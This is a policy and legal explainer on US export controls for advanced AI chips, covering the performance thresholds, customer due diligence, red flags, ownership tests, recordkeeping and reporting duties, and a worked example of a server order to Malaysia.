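# Customer checks and recordkeeping under AI chip export controls, and whether regulators can enforce them

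## Which AI chips need an export license, and who handles them on the way to the user?

A company that wants to ship the most powerful artificial intelligence chips to certain countries or customers must first get an export license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department. BIS also writes the export rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and investigates companies that may have broken them. The EAR cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

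Most goods can be exported without permission. When permission is needed, it is usually an export license, which allows a specified shipment to specified parties and often carries conditions. BIS has also issued standing permissions, called license exceptions, for some kinds of trade. A seller who meets the published conditions of an exception can ship without applying for a license.

A shipment can need a license because of what the goods are and where they are going. It can also need one because of the recipient, even if the goods are ordinary. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to which exports need a license, and it usually refuses that license. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts 143 parties added to the list in 2025, one removed, and no changes in the first half of 2026. A shipment can also need a license because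 of its intended use, and since November 2026 one such use has been renting out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The EAR also apply outside the United States, to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers between parties within a foreign country. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, they cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or tools. Without these rules, the chip controls would not cover most of the chips they target, because factories in Taiwan make the leading AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on the fact that manufacturers can hardly make chips this advanced without American tools. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) calls it "extremely challenging" to exceed the bureau's thresholds without them.

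### How a chip crosses the threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts controlled goods by classification number. Advanced chips fall under 3A090. Computers and circuit assemblies that contain them fall under 4A090, so a seller cannot avoid the rules by mounting the chip in a server first. Some of these products are classified elsewhere on the list, for instance because they encrypt data. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added paragraphs marked ".z" to nine classifications to apply the same controls to them.

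What puts a chip into 3A090 is mainly a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition stands in a technical note to 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models consist mostly of such steps. The factor of 2 reflects the industry's practice of counting each one as two operations. A manufacturer's published speed normally includes this doubling, so in practice one just multiplies the published speed by the bit length.

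Nvidia's H100, used for many of the large AI models of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each operation counts for half as much, so the result is nearly the same. The formula includes the bit length so that a designer cannot change a chip's standing by quoting its speed at a different precision. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the definition of TPP excludes that shortcut.

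The 2023 rule set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. A chip below that threshold can still be controlled if it has a high "performance density", which BIS calculates by dividing TPP by the area of the silicon in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the stricter paragraph, 3A090.a, if its density is 5.92 or more. This stops a buyer from collecting many small chips that together match the performance of a few large ones. A second paragraph, 3A090.b, covers a band of weaker chips. Below a TPP of 4,800, however, the controls apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centers, which excludes most gaming hardware.

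BIS's original tests, issued in October 2022, also covered how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections but the same raw computing power. BIS concluded that certain chips outside the controls could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones, and it dropped the connection test in October 2023.

Even a chip far above the threshold needs no license for many destinations. The EAR sort countries into groups, and the important one here is D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats Macau the same way. The 2023 rule required licenses for D:5, D:1 and D:4, except for close partners that also appear in certain favored groups. On 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia,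 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Diversion means that goods reach a user, use or place that BIS did not authorize. Buyers in those five countries with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt, provided the seller reports the transactions.

Whether a chip needs a license also depends on where the buyer or its parent company is headquartered. An H100 going to a British company's data center in London needs no license on the grounds described so far, but the same chip needs one if it is going to the London office of a company with a Chinese parent. This requirement dates from November 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) summarizes a reminder that BIS issued on 31 May 2026, apparently because it thought some exporters had lost sight of the rule. Sellers therefore have to check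 not only the shipping address, which is easy, but also the buyer's ultimate ownership, which is often hard to establish for a private company in a third country.

### From the designer to the data center

The company that designs an AI chip usually does not manufacture it. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' specifications. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is generally TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry, or a separate packaging and testing company such as ASE or Amkor, then joins the processor to its memory and seals the package.

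The designer knows exactly what the chip can do, but the foundry knows much less. According to BIS's 2025 rule, contracts may forbid a foundry to analyze the customer's design file, and a chip's performance is hard to determine from the file anyway. The foundry can immediately verify the manufacturing process it used, and it can get the number of transistors from the packager. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 threshold. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and then hire another company to package it into something more powerful.

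A foundry has little to worry about when Nvidia places an order, but a little-known designer may understate its chip's performance and secretly be buying for a Chinese firm. BIS has seen persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, so the 2025 rule now requires foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a. They can rebut that presumption, chiefly by relying on designers or packagers that BIS has approved or that meet its criteria. A foundry has little reason to know who the final user is, because its customer is the designer.

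*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips are sold after packaging. Some end customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy complete machines from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. A third route runs through distributors. A few large firms dominate this business, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely sell to end customers and instead supply resellers, which are numerous, often small, and spread around the world.

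On a direct sale the designer or server builder deals with the user and can ask what it likes. Each extra link weakens that. A distributor knows its reseller and has to take the reseller's word for the rest, while the reseller may be the only firm in the chain that has ever spoken to the buyer. So on the longer routes the best information about the final user tends to sit with the smallest companies, and the large compliance departments are several contracts away. (A reseller's knowledge is only useful to BIS if the reseller is honest, of course.)

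Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a distributor or reseller later does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them, Avellar and Grunewald explain. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it from deliberate ignorance. A foreign reseller is liable under American law for an illegal resale, but proving one can require access to company records abroad, and perhaps inspections, for which BIS would need a foreign government's cooperation. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following the paper trail of every chip is not feasible. They see document checks mainly as a way to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

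The chips end up in a data center, whose operator is not always the user either. A cloud provider owns or leases the chips and sells time on them over a network. BIS advised in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity in this way is not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in a third country. The November 2026 rule restricts this practice but does not ban it. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total (about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Only the operator can see who its tenants are, so the exporter must now find out from the operator.

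It is hard to determine how many controlled chips pass along these routes each year. Exporters file shipment details electronically before the goods leave, and BIS can read the filings, but the government keeps them confidential for commercial and security reasons. Counting licenses would not help much, because one license can cover a large quantity of chips and many destinations need none. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company had shipped six million processors of its Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's, over four quarters. That figure overstates Nvidia's exports because it includes sales inside the United States, and it leaves out every other maker, but it puts the trade in the millions of units a year.

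### The rules in force in December 2026

Several of these rules changed in the autumn of 2026, and descriptions from even that summer are partly out of date.

- October 2022: BIS created the controls on advanced chips and the computers that contain them, aimed at China. They remain in force in amended form.
- October 2023, mostly effective 17 November 2023: BIS set the present performance tests, extended the license requirement to more countries and introduced the headquarters test. In force.
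- 15 January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule set up a worldwide licensing system. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes two survivors: a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.
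- 16 January 2025: the Due Diligence Rule introduced the presumption for foundries and packagers. In force. Chip designers that want BIS's approval have until 31 December 2026 to apply, after the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date from April. The November 2026 rule left some designers with fewer ways around the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are.
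- 30 September 2025: the Affiliates Rule extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies that listed parties own by half or more. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026. The rule needed no further action by BIS to take effect after that date, only the absence of a new suspension.
- 15 January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for certain exports from the United States to China and Macau. BIS now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200, if the applicant meets a set of conditions. In force.
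- 19 November 2026: BIS added the data-center control and the five new countries. In force, though as an interim rule, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. Its text speaks of "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules have "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order, and means the same chips.

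## What must a seller find out about a buyer?

Most of what a seller must find out about a buyer follows from the word "knowledge" in the EAR. Many of the rules forbid a shipment only if the seller knows something about it, such as that the goods will end up in a weapons program. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps a seller takes to learn who the buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. The nearest thing to an official procedure for these checks is BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an appendix to the EAR that dates from 1996 and has since grown to include 29 warning signs.

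BIS offers the procedure as guidance that "does not change or interpret the EAR", so skipping a step is not an offense in itself. But if the goods are diverted, BIS can cite the skipped step as evidence that the seller knew this would happen or avoided finding out.

### From screening to a decision

Sellers begin by screening names, because a company that ships to a party on the Entity List without the required license can face civil penalties even if it didn't recognize the name. The US government publishes a Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with lists that the Treasury and State Departments keep. A careful seller checks everyone in the transaction against it, including the purchaser, the freight company and the final user. In guidance to financial institutions, BIS (2024) recommended giving heavy weight to a customer's presence on one of its lists, although a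 listing does not by itself bar the customer from banking services.

Screening catches only names that the government already has, so the next step is to look for red flags, meaning anything abnormal about a transaction that suggests the goods may be headed for a forbidden user, use or place. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Other red flags include a buyer who offers cash for an expensive machine that people normally finance, a buyer who turns down the installation and training that come with it, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination.

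If nothing of the kind turns up, the seller can take the customer's word. Unless the EAR expressly require more, it has no duty to "go behind" what the customer has told it. A red flag changes that. The seller now has to ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination, and then look at all the information again. If the answers explain the oddity, the sale can go ahead. If they do not, the seller should either drop the transaction or send BIS everything it has, for instance as a license application, and wait. A seller that ships anyway risks a finding that it had knowledge. (A seller unsure whether something is a red flag at all can phone the Office of Export Enforcement, whose number BIS prints in the guidance.)

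### What counts as knowing

The law firm MassPoint quotes the EAR's full definition of knowledge in a note on the rules for banks. The definition covers positive knowledge that something exists or is substantially certain to happen, as well as awareness of a high probability that it exists or will happen. BIS can infer awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning them. So a seller can "know" that its servers are going to China even if nobody has told it. The definition sets no numerical threshold for a high probability.

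Without the part about avoidance, a seller could escape liability by telling its staff never to ask where the goods are going. BIS calls this self-blinding and says, in a similar example, that a company must not have its sales force discourage customers from discussing the end use. Avoiding bad news does not protect the company from liability, and BIS would usually treat such a policy as an aggravating factor.

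BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole company. Suppose a salesman in Singapore learns that a batch of servers will be sent on to Shenzhen and tells no one. The company may be liable even if its compliance department found nothing wrong with the sale. BIS therefore expects firms to have procedures for passing such information to senior people who can evaluate it.

The same standard generally protects a server builder if a distributor's customer later resells the builder's machines to a Chinese company without a license. A builder that sold in good faith, and either saw no red flags or looked into the ones it saw, had no reason to think the resale highly probable. It was also entitled to rely on what its customer told it until it had reason to doubt the customer.

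A seller can also acquire knowledge after the sale. Servers need repairs and spare parts, and each request for service is a new transaction. BIS counts uncertainty about an item's license history as a red flag, including when someone asks the seller to install, upgrade or maintain it. If a company learns from a repair request that its servers are somewhere they should not be, and repairs them anyway, it may be acting with knowledge of a violation, which is a separate offense.

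### The warning signs for AI chips

Bakeries and lasers are of limited help to someone who sells servers. On 13 May 2025 the bureau published BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), with eleven further red flags:

- The customer never received advanced AI chips before October 2022.
- The customer did receive them before then, but the exports have risen significantly since.
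- The customer gives only a residential address, and the order is too large for personal use.
- The company has little or no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
- The final delivery or installation address is unknown, or the seller cannot establish where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The consignee is a business with no evident need for many AI chips, such as a mail center or a freight forwarder.
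- The customer shares an address, or nearly shares one, with a party on the Consolidated Screening List.
- The end user's address turns out to be a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.
- The purchaser's address is in a country for which these chips need a license.
- The data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.
- A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users have their headquarters outside China.

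The first two signs apply to nearly every large buyer. Companies began building AI data centers on a large scale after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a big buyer in 2026 has usually either entered the market since October 2022 or bought far more since then. Read literally, the list requires sellers to inquire into almost every large sale, which leaves little room for the principle that a seller may take an ordinary customer's word. These two signs also do very little to distinguish smugglers from honest buyers. The signs about premises, power and cooling are more useful, because those would be expensive for a shell company to fake.

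BIS added seven checks for new customers, especially those outside a group of mostly allied countries. The seller should find out when the company was formed, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. It should warn the customer that the chips are subject to the EAR and get a signed certificate that names the end user and the intended use. It should also get a written statement from the data center that the end user is authorized to operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS considers it best practice to visit the site or have an independent auditor confirm the statement. Data centers that can run 10 megawatts or more of such servers merit closer scrutiny, because they could give Chinese companies access to many chips for training AI models.

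The guidance ends with a list of information worth requesting, including a copy of the customer's business license and, if the customer plans to resell, the name and address of the next buyer. The customer should also promise to pass the EAR's requirements on to its own customers. Reluctance to sign any of this may be a red flag too.

The law firm note A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded* accurately describes these checks as recommended, but that may reassure sellers too much. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement* treats the guidance as preparation for more cases based on "high probability". That seems the better reading, because once BIS has published a list of signs, a seller who saw four of them and still shipped will struggle to argue that it never considered diversion.

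The checks have since become mandatory for some sales. In its summary of the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security states that chip exporters, data centers and foreign foundries "are required to perform robust due diligence" on their customers as part of complying with the new data-center control. They must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau, which is a broader check than finding out where the parent company is based. A seller covered by that requirement can hardly rely on the absence of red flags, because the 1996 guidance has always made an exception for express requirements. It is less clear how much diligence counts as robust. On the day the rule took effect, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call in Malaysia for clearer guidance and support for companies.

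### Where is the ultimate parent?

To apply the headquarters test, a seller has to trace the buyer's ownership up to a company that no other company controls, then establish whether that company or the buyer is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. This is simple for a subsidiary of Tencent but harder for a startup that has moved its registered office from Beijing to Singapore and kept most of its engineers in Beijing. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates the test without defining "headquartered" or "ultimate parent", so the seller has to use its judgment.

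BIS issued that guidance on 31 May 2026, after exporters had asked whether it was still enforcing the test. The confusion arose because part of the requirement had moved within the regulations. In 2023 BIS had put it in section 744.23, among the controls on particular users. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved the requirement for the stronger chips, those in the ".a" paragraphs, to section 742.6, alongside the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, an exporter could reasonably wonder whether the older test still applied. The requirement for the weaker ".b" chips had stayed in section 744.23, so the doubt concerned only the stronger chips, which BIS most wanted to control.

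BIS answered in the guidance that the requirement still applied, because it predated the Diffusion Rule and the promise not to enforce covered only the requirements that rule had added. A spokesperson also told reporters that the requirements had "been in place since 2023", according to Quartz (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, disagreed. In a post that Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) reproduced, he argued that BIS had to issue the guidance because its own non-enforcement had opened a gap for firms such as a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia. He added that such subsidiaries could have ordered chips directly from TSMC, and that BIS had not made clear whether it was enforcing the due diligence rule for foundries.

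BIS's documents from May 2025 support both sides on whether the license requirement still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. Its diversion guidance from that month made it a red flag if a seller could not tell whether a customer's parent was in China, which suggests that the parent's location still mattered. But the same guidance told sellers to warn customers that the chips needed a license for certain destinations, and its suggested warning did not mention Chinese subsidiaries elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes this as "ambiguity", which is about right. The requirement probably never lapsed on paper, but for roughly a year a seller could believe in good faith that it had, and BIS did not correct that belief.

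Tom's Hardware carried a claim that hundreds of thousands of chips reached Chinese subsidiaries in that time, while NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the number was unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) evidently thought that some had arrived, or might have, since it added that bona fide data center operators did not have to stop using or servicing the chips they held "until further notice". The November 2026 rule has ended the dispute over new sales, because in it BIS lists the headquarters test among its existing controls.

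### Companies that listed parties own

A Chinese company on the Entity List can set up a subsidiary under a new name, and a seller who checks that name against the list will find no match. BIS has traditionally treated such a subsidiary as "legally distinct" from its parent, so the parent's listing did not extend to it.

The Affiliates Rule, with its 50 percent ownership threshold, was meant to change this. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the threshold included indirect stakes and the combined stakes of several listed parties. The rule covered owners on the Entity List, owners on a separate list of military end users, and owners under some Treasury sanctions. If the owners faced different restrictions, the strictest applied.

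The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks, from 29 September to 10 November 2025, and a temporary license from BIS permitted some of the transactions the rule would otherwise have blocked during that time. BIS then suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China. It was due to return on 9 November 2026, but that day BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. According to Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signaled an extension in September and cited efforts to reach a broader deal with China. As of December 2026, the rule is not in force, and whether it returns seems to depend mostly on the negotiations.

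Complying with this rule would take much more work than screening names. Suppose one listed company owns 30 percent of a Malaysian firm and another owns 20 percent. Neither controls the firm, but their combined stake is 50 percent, so the restrictions apply. Indirect holdings make the calculation harder. The Treasury has long had a 50 percent rule for its own sanctions. If sanctioned parties own at least half of a company, the Treasury counts that company's whole stake in the buyer. So if a sanctioned company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which in turn owns 50 percent of the buyer, the Treasury counts 50 percent, not 30 (60 percent of 50). A seller that follows this method has to work out the ownership of every company in the chain before adding up the stakes.

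Many firms lacked data on their buyers' owners, and Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* observes that the rule, which applied immediately, was a challenge for businesses without ready access to it. Under the last of the 29 red flags in BIS's KYC guidance, a seller that knows a buyer has a listed owner must determine what percentage that owner holds. If it cannot, it must get any license that a sale to that owner would require. The suspension of the rule also covers this red flag.

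For AI chips, the headquarters test already covers some of the firms that the Affiliates Rule would cover, since a subsidiary of a listed Chinese company has a Chinese parent. The Affiliates Rule would add firms such as the Malaysian one above, which could have its headquarters in Kuala Lumpur and no ultimate parent in China. It would also cover subsidiaries of listed companies based outside the D:5 countries. During the suspension, a seller may treat such firms as unlisted, but it cannot ignore what it knows about them. The National Law Review notes that BIS has cautioned exporters to assess red flags when dealing with an unlisted subsidiary of a listed party.

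### An order for 500 servers

A hypothetical order shows how these duties work together. In December 2026, a company in Johor, Malaysia, asks an American server builder for 500 servers with eight Nvidia H100s each. The company registered in June and says it is a reseller with a customer waiting. The 4,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 63 million, more than five times the level at which the November rule restricts computing for Chinese companies.

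The builder screens the reseller and its directors and finds nothing, which proves little because a six-month-old company has had hardly any time to get onto a list. But the reseller raises clear red flags. It has no business history and bought no chips before October 2022, when it did not exist. It also will not be using the servers, and BIS wants sellers to resolve any uncertainty about the ultimate owner or user before they proceed, particularly with advanced computing items. The builder therefore has to inquire before accepting the order.

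It can learn a fair amount for a modest sum. The reseller can supply its business license and a company register extract that shows its direct shareholders. It can name its customer, say a data center operator nearby, and the builder can call that operator on a number it found for itself. Engineering helps too. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 500 of them need roughly 5 megawatts before cooling. The builder can ask to see the operator's power contract and can send somebody to look at the hall. (The order alone comes to only half of BIS's 10-megawatt mark. A buyer who wanted to avoid the extra scrutiny could spread a larger purchase over several buildings.)

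The builder cannot verify other facts. If the reseller's main shareholder is a holding company in a place with a closed register, the builder has only a signed statement about who owns that company. It cannot compel a bank to reveal who is paying. A visit before delivery shows an empty room with enough electricity, which would look the same whether the project is honest or someone plans to truck the servers elsewhere after a month. The operator may not yet know who its own tenants will be.

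If the reseller will not name its customer, the red flags remain unresolved, and the builder must either refuse the sale or refer the matter to BIS. The builder has the same two options if the closed register keeps it from identifying the parent, because BIS treats an unknown parent as a red flag in itself. If the parent is Chinese, the sale needs a license whatever the destination country.

Suppose instead that every answer is satisfactory. Until 18 November 2026 the builder could have shipped based on its own checks. Now it needs a license, because Malaysia is one of the five countries that BIS added. The builder must support its application with documents about the transaction, and it must not misstate or conceal anything material. BIS then decides whether to grant the license. The builder doesn't need one if the end user has an American parent, provided it reports the sale. This gives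 a dishonest reseller a reason to invent an American customer, though the builder can check by calling the supposed parent.

The KYC duty matters most where no license is needed. If the same reseller were in the Philippines, which is not among the five countries, and had a Philippine customer with no Chinese ownership, the builder would not need BIS's approval for the sale. The builder could ship once it had explained the red flags to its own satisfaction and had no reason to think the data center would serve Chinese companies on a large scale. It would have no general duty to check a year later whether the servers were still there.

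### How far down the chain should a seller look?

One reason to ask more of sellers is that the knowledge standard in effect rewards them for keeping their distance from customers. The ban on self-blinding covers deliberate ignorance, but a company that sells through distributors for ordinary commercial reasons also learns less about its users than one that sells to them directly, and so runs less legal risk. Sellers also have leverage abroad that BIS often lacks. They can write a right of inspection into the contract, withhold delivery until they have seen the site, or refuse to service machines that have been moved. Sending an engineer to a site for a week costs little compared with an order worth more than $100 million.

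But a seller has no contract with its customer's customer and no power to demand documents. Resellers keep their buyers' names secret because a supplier that knew them could sell to those buyers directly. If sellers were held responsible for resales they could not foresee, many would stop supplying new companies, or whole countries, and most of the firms they turned away would be honest. The six weeks in which the Affiliates Rule was in force suggest that a duty to trace owners soon requires more information than companies have. Avellar and Grunewald think it infeasible to follow the paper trail of every chip, so they would presumably object to a general duty too.

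These objections are strong against requiring sellers to track every chip through every resale. They are much weaker against requiring sellers to identify the building where a large order of servers will first go into service, and to confirm with its operator that it expects them, however many resellers are involved. These servers need megawatts of power and extensive cooling, so only a limited number of sites can house them, and a seller can check a site without knowing the reseller's whole business. BIS already recommends most of these checks. Making them compulsory above a certain order size would burden honest buyers little, and shell companies could no longer use their easiest excuse, that the customer's identity is confidential. This would not stop a buyer from installing the servers, passing the check and then moving them.

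## Which records must be kept, and what must be reported?

Companies must keep nearly every record they have of an export. They have to report much less to BIS, and most of what they report describes the sale rather than what happened to the goods afterward. If someone moves a batch of servers after delivery, BIS has to work out what happened from company files and a fairly small number of reports.

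### What companies must keep

*Part 762*, the recordkeeping part of BIS's EAR, sets out the general duty to keep records. It covers exports from the United States, any known re-export or diversion of those goods, and other transactions subject to the EAR. Everyone under US jurisdiction who takes part must keep records, including agents such as freight forwarders. Companies abroad must also keep them if another provision of the EAR requires it.

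The records that must be kept include contracts, correspondence, memoranda, notes, financial records, "export control documents" and anything else that pertains to the transaction. ASA's *Record Keeping for Exports* (2017), a trade association's bulletin for aviation suppliers, gives the license, the license application and the dock receipt as examples of export control documents. An email in which a salesman wonders why a new customer has no website is also a record, and BIS could use it to infer what the company knew.

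A company must document an inquiry it turns down if the proposed deal is one that a reasonably prudent exporter would think likely to lead to a violation, but it doesn't have to document every inquiry it rejects. A server builder that refuses a suspicious order must therefore keep the correspondence. Part 762 doesn't require it to tell BIS, and the same buyer can try another seller.

BIS exempts 36 kinds of document from its recordkeeping rules, most of them office paperwork such as check request forms. It also exempts inspection certificates and warranty certificates, which could help to show where a machine ended up. For certain firearms, BIS does require companies to keep warranty certificates issued for foreign addresses, along with the serial number of each exported gun, but it has no such requirement for chips. A builder that prints serial numbers on its packing list must keep the list,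 but Part 762 does not require it to print them.

The general recordkeeping rule covers only records "made or obtained". A company must therefore keep the records it has, but the rule rarely requires it to create new ones.

Companies must keep records for five years from the export, from any later re-export or diversion that they know of, or from the end of the transaction, whichever comes last. They can keep electronic copies if the system preserves the first image and logs every later change. A system of digital images must also be able to find all the records of a transaction by a party's name, a country or a document number. BIS does not require records to be searchable by serial number, so an investigator who finds a server in Shenzhen may struggle to trace it back to a sale.

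BIS can inspect and copy these records at no charge. In the United States, it first asks for voluntary cooperation, then issues a subpoena, and can then ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Once any government agency has requested a record, even informally, the company may not destroy it without written permission, however old it is. Companies abroad must also produce their required records on request, but Part 762 contains no subpoena or court procedure for them. In practice, BIS depends on the company wanting to keep buying American goods, or on help from the local government.

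### The filing before the goods leave

BIS gets some records without asking for them. Before an export, the exporter or its freight forwarder files Electronic Export Information through a government system called the Automated Export System. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the system then issues a transaction number as proof of filing. The filing includes the parties, the goods, their quantity and value, and the destination, and BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can all see it.

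Exporters nearly always have to file for expensive servers, even if the shipment needs no license. But the filing system records only goods that leave the United States. If a builder assembles servers in Taiwan and ships them straight to Malaysia, the EAR apply to the shipment, but it produces no American export filing. BIS learns of the shipment only if the seller applies for a license, has to submit a special report, or answers a question. This is a serious limitation because many of the servers never pass through an American port.

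### The papers behind one order

Take again the order for 500 servers in Johor, and suppose that the builder is satisfied, BIS grants a license and the servers leave California by air. The shipment would leave roughly these papers:

| Paper | Who makes it | What the EAR require |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Reseller | The builder must keep it and, under BIS's 2026 instructions, attach it to the license application |
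| Ownership papers and end-use statement | Reseller and data center | The builder must keep whatever it obtains |
| License application and license | Builder and BIS | The builder needs the license before it ships |
| Commercial invoice | Builder | The invoice must carry a warning that US export rules apply, and the builder must keep it |
| Electronic export filing | Builder or forwarder | One of them must file before export |
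| Air waybill | Airline or forwarder | The builder must keep its copy |
| Tracking data | Carrier | The builder must keep what it obtains but need not ask for any |
| Receiving report | Warehouse or data center | No general duty to make one |
| Inventory log | Data center | No general duty to make one |

Under BIS's *Part 748*, as it stood in May 2026, every license application for advanced AI chips had to include a purchase order, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered. A seller with an order for 4,000 chips therefore generally could not get a license for 10,000 and look for other buyers later. The applicant also had to state the total TPP of the goods and describe the end use in detail, since BIS did not accept an answer such as "research". The purchase order requirement appears beside an instruction about the AI Diffusion Rule's country allocations, so the rescission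 of that rule in November 2026 may have removed or changed it.

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor could compare these records for a random sample of chips. The auditor would first check the parties, quantities and destination on the license against the purchase order, invoice and export filing, then against the waybill and tracking data, and finally against the receiving report. If the license covers 4,000 chips and the warehouse recorded 3,200, somebody has to explain the other 800.

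BIS already has the authority to do this, but Avellar and Grunewald find it unclear how systematically it does so. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. An American company, the carrier and the government produce most of the early documents, but the proof of arrival comes from the warehouse or data center. That makes deception easier, because the receiving site may be part of the scheme and a dishonest reseller needs only one convincing receiving report.

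### Where are the servers now?

Even if all the documents are genuine, they cover the chips only up to delivery. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, BIS's license applications and export filings show the total that companies have shipped over time, not what is on a site today. For the Johor order, BIS would have a record of 4,000 chips sent to a named building in December 2026, and that record would be the same in 2028 even if the operator had sold half of them.

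Avellar and Grunewald attribute this to the absence of inventory logs from the list in Part 762. Strictly speaking, the catch-all would cover a log that an American seller happened to obtain, but no one has a general duty to write one or keep it current. The company best placed to do so is a foreign data center that may never have dealt with BIS.

BIS does demand more detail for some other goods. Under BIS's *Part 743*, exporters of high-performance computers to certain countries must report the serial numbers, the end user and the waybill number by the end of the month after shipment. This duty depends on an older performance measure and on its own list of countries, so it does not cover AI chips as a class. Sellers of thermal cameras must report serial numbers as well, if they export more than 100 without an individual license to some friendly countries. It is odd that a shipment of cameras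 to an ally can call for more detail than a hall full of AI servers. Still, these are one-time reports. They would help BIS to identify a machine that turned up in the wrong place, but would not tell it that the machine had moved. (A registry of chips, which some people have proposed, would also have to record later transfers.)

The EAR contain one much better model. BIS can approve a foreign buyer in advance as a "validated end-user", after which sellers can ship eligible goods to it without a license for each order. In the autumn of 2024 BIS extended this program to data centers. According to BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, an approved data center must report twice a year, by 15 January and 15 July, and include:

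- its current inventory of the goods it received under the program
- the dates on which they arrived and who received them
- how it is using its computing power
- its current customers and what they use the computing power for

Companies that re-export goods to these data centers must also report the quantities and values twice a year. BIS can then compare the deliveries sellers report with the stock the operator reports. It can also review the operator's records on site. The operator may transfer the equipment within the country only to another of its own approved locations.

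If the Johor operator were in the program and a server went missing, within six months it would have to admit the loss or report a false figure to BIS. Reporting a false figure is an offense, and BIS can prove it without first finding the server. That seems a large improvement on the ordinary rule. But the reports rely on the operator's own count, and an operator that plans to divert chips is unlikely to volunteer for a program that lets US officials examine its books.

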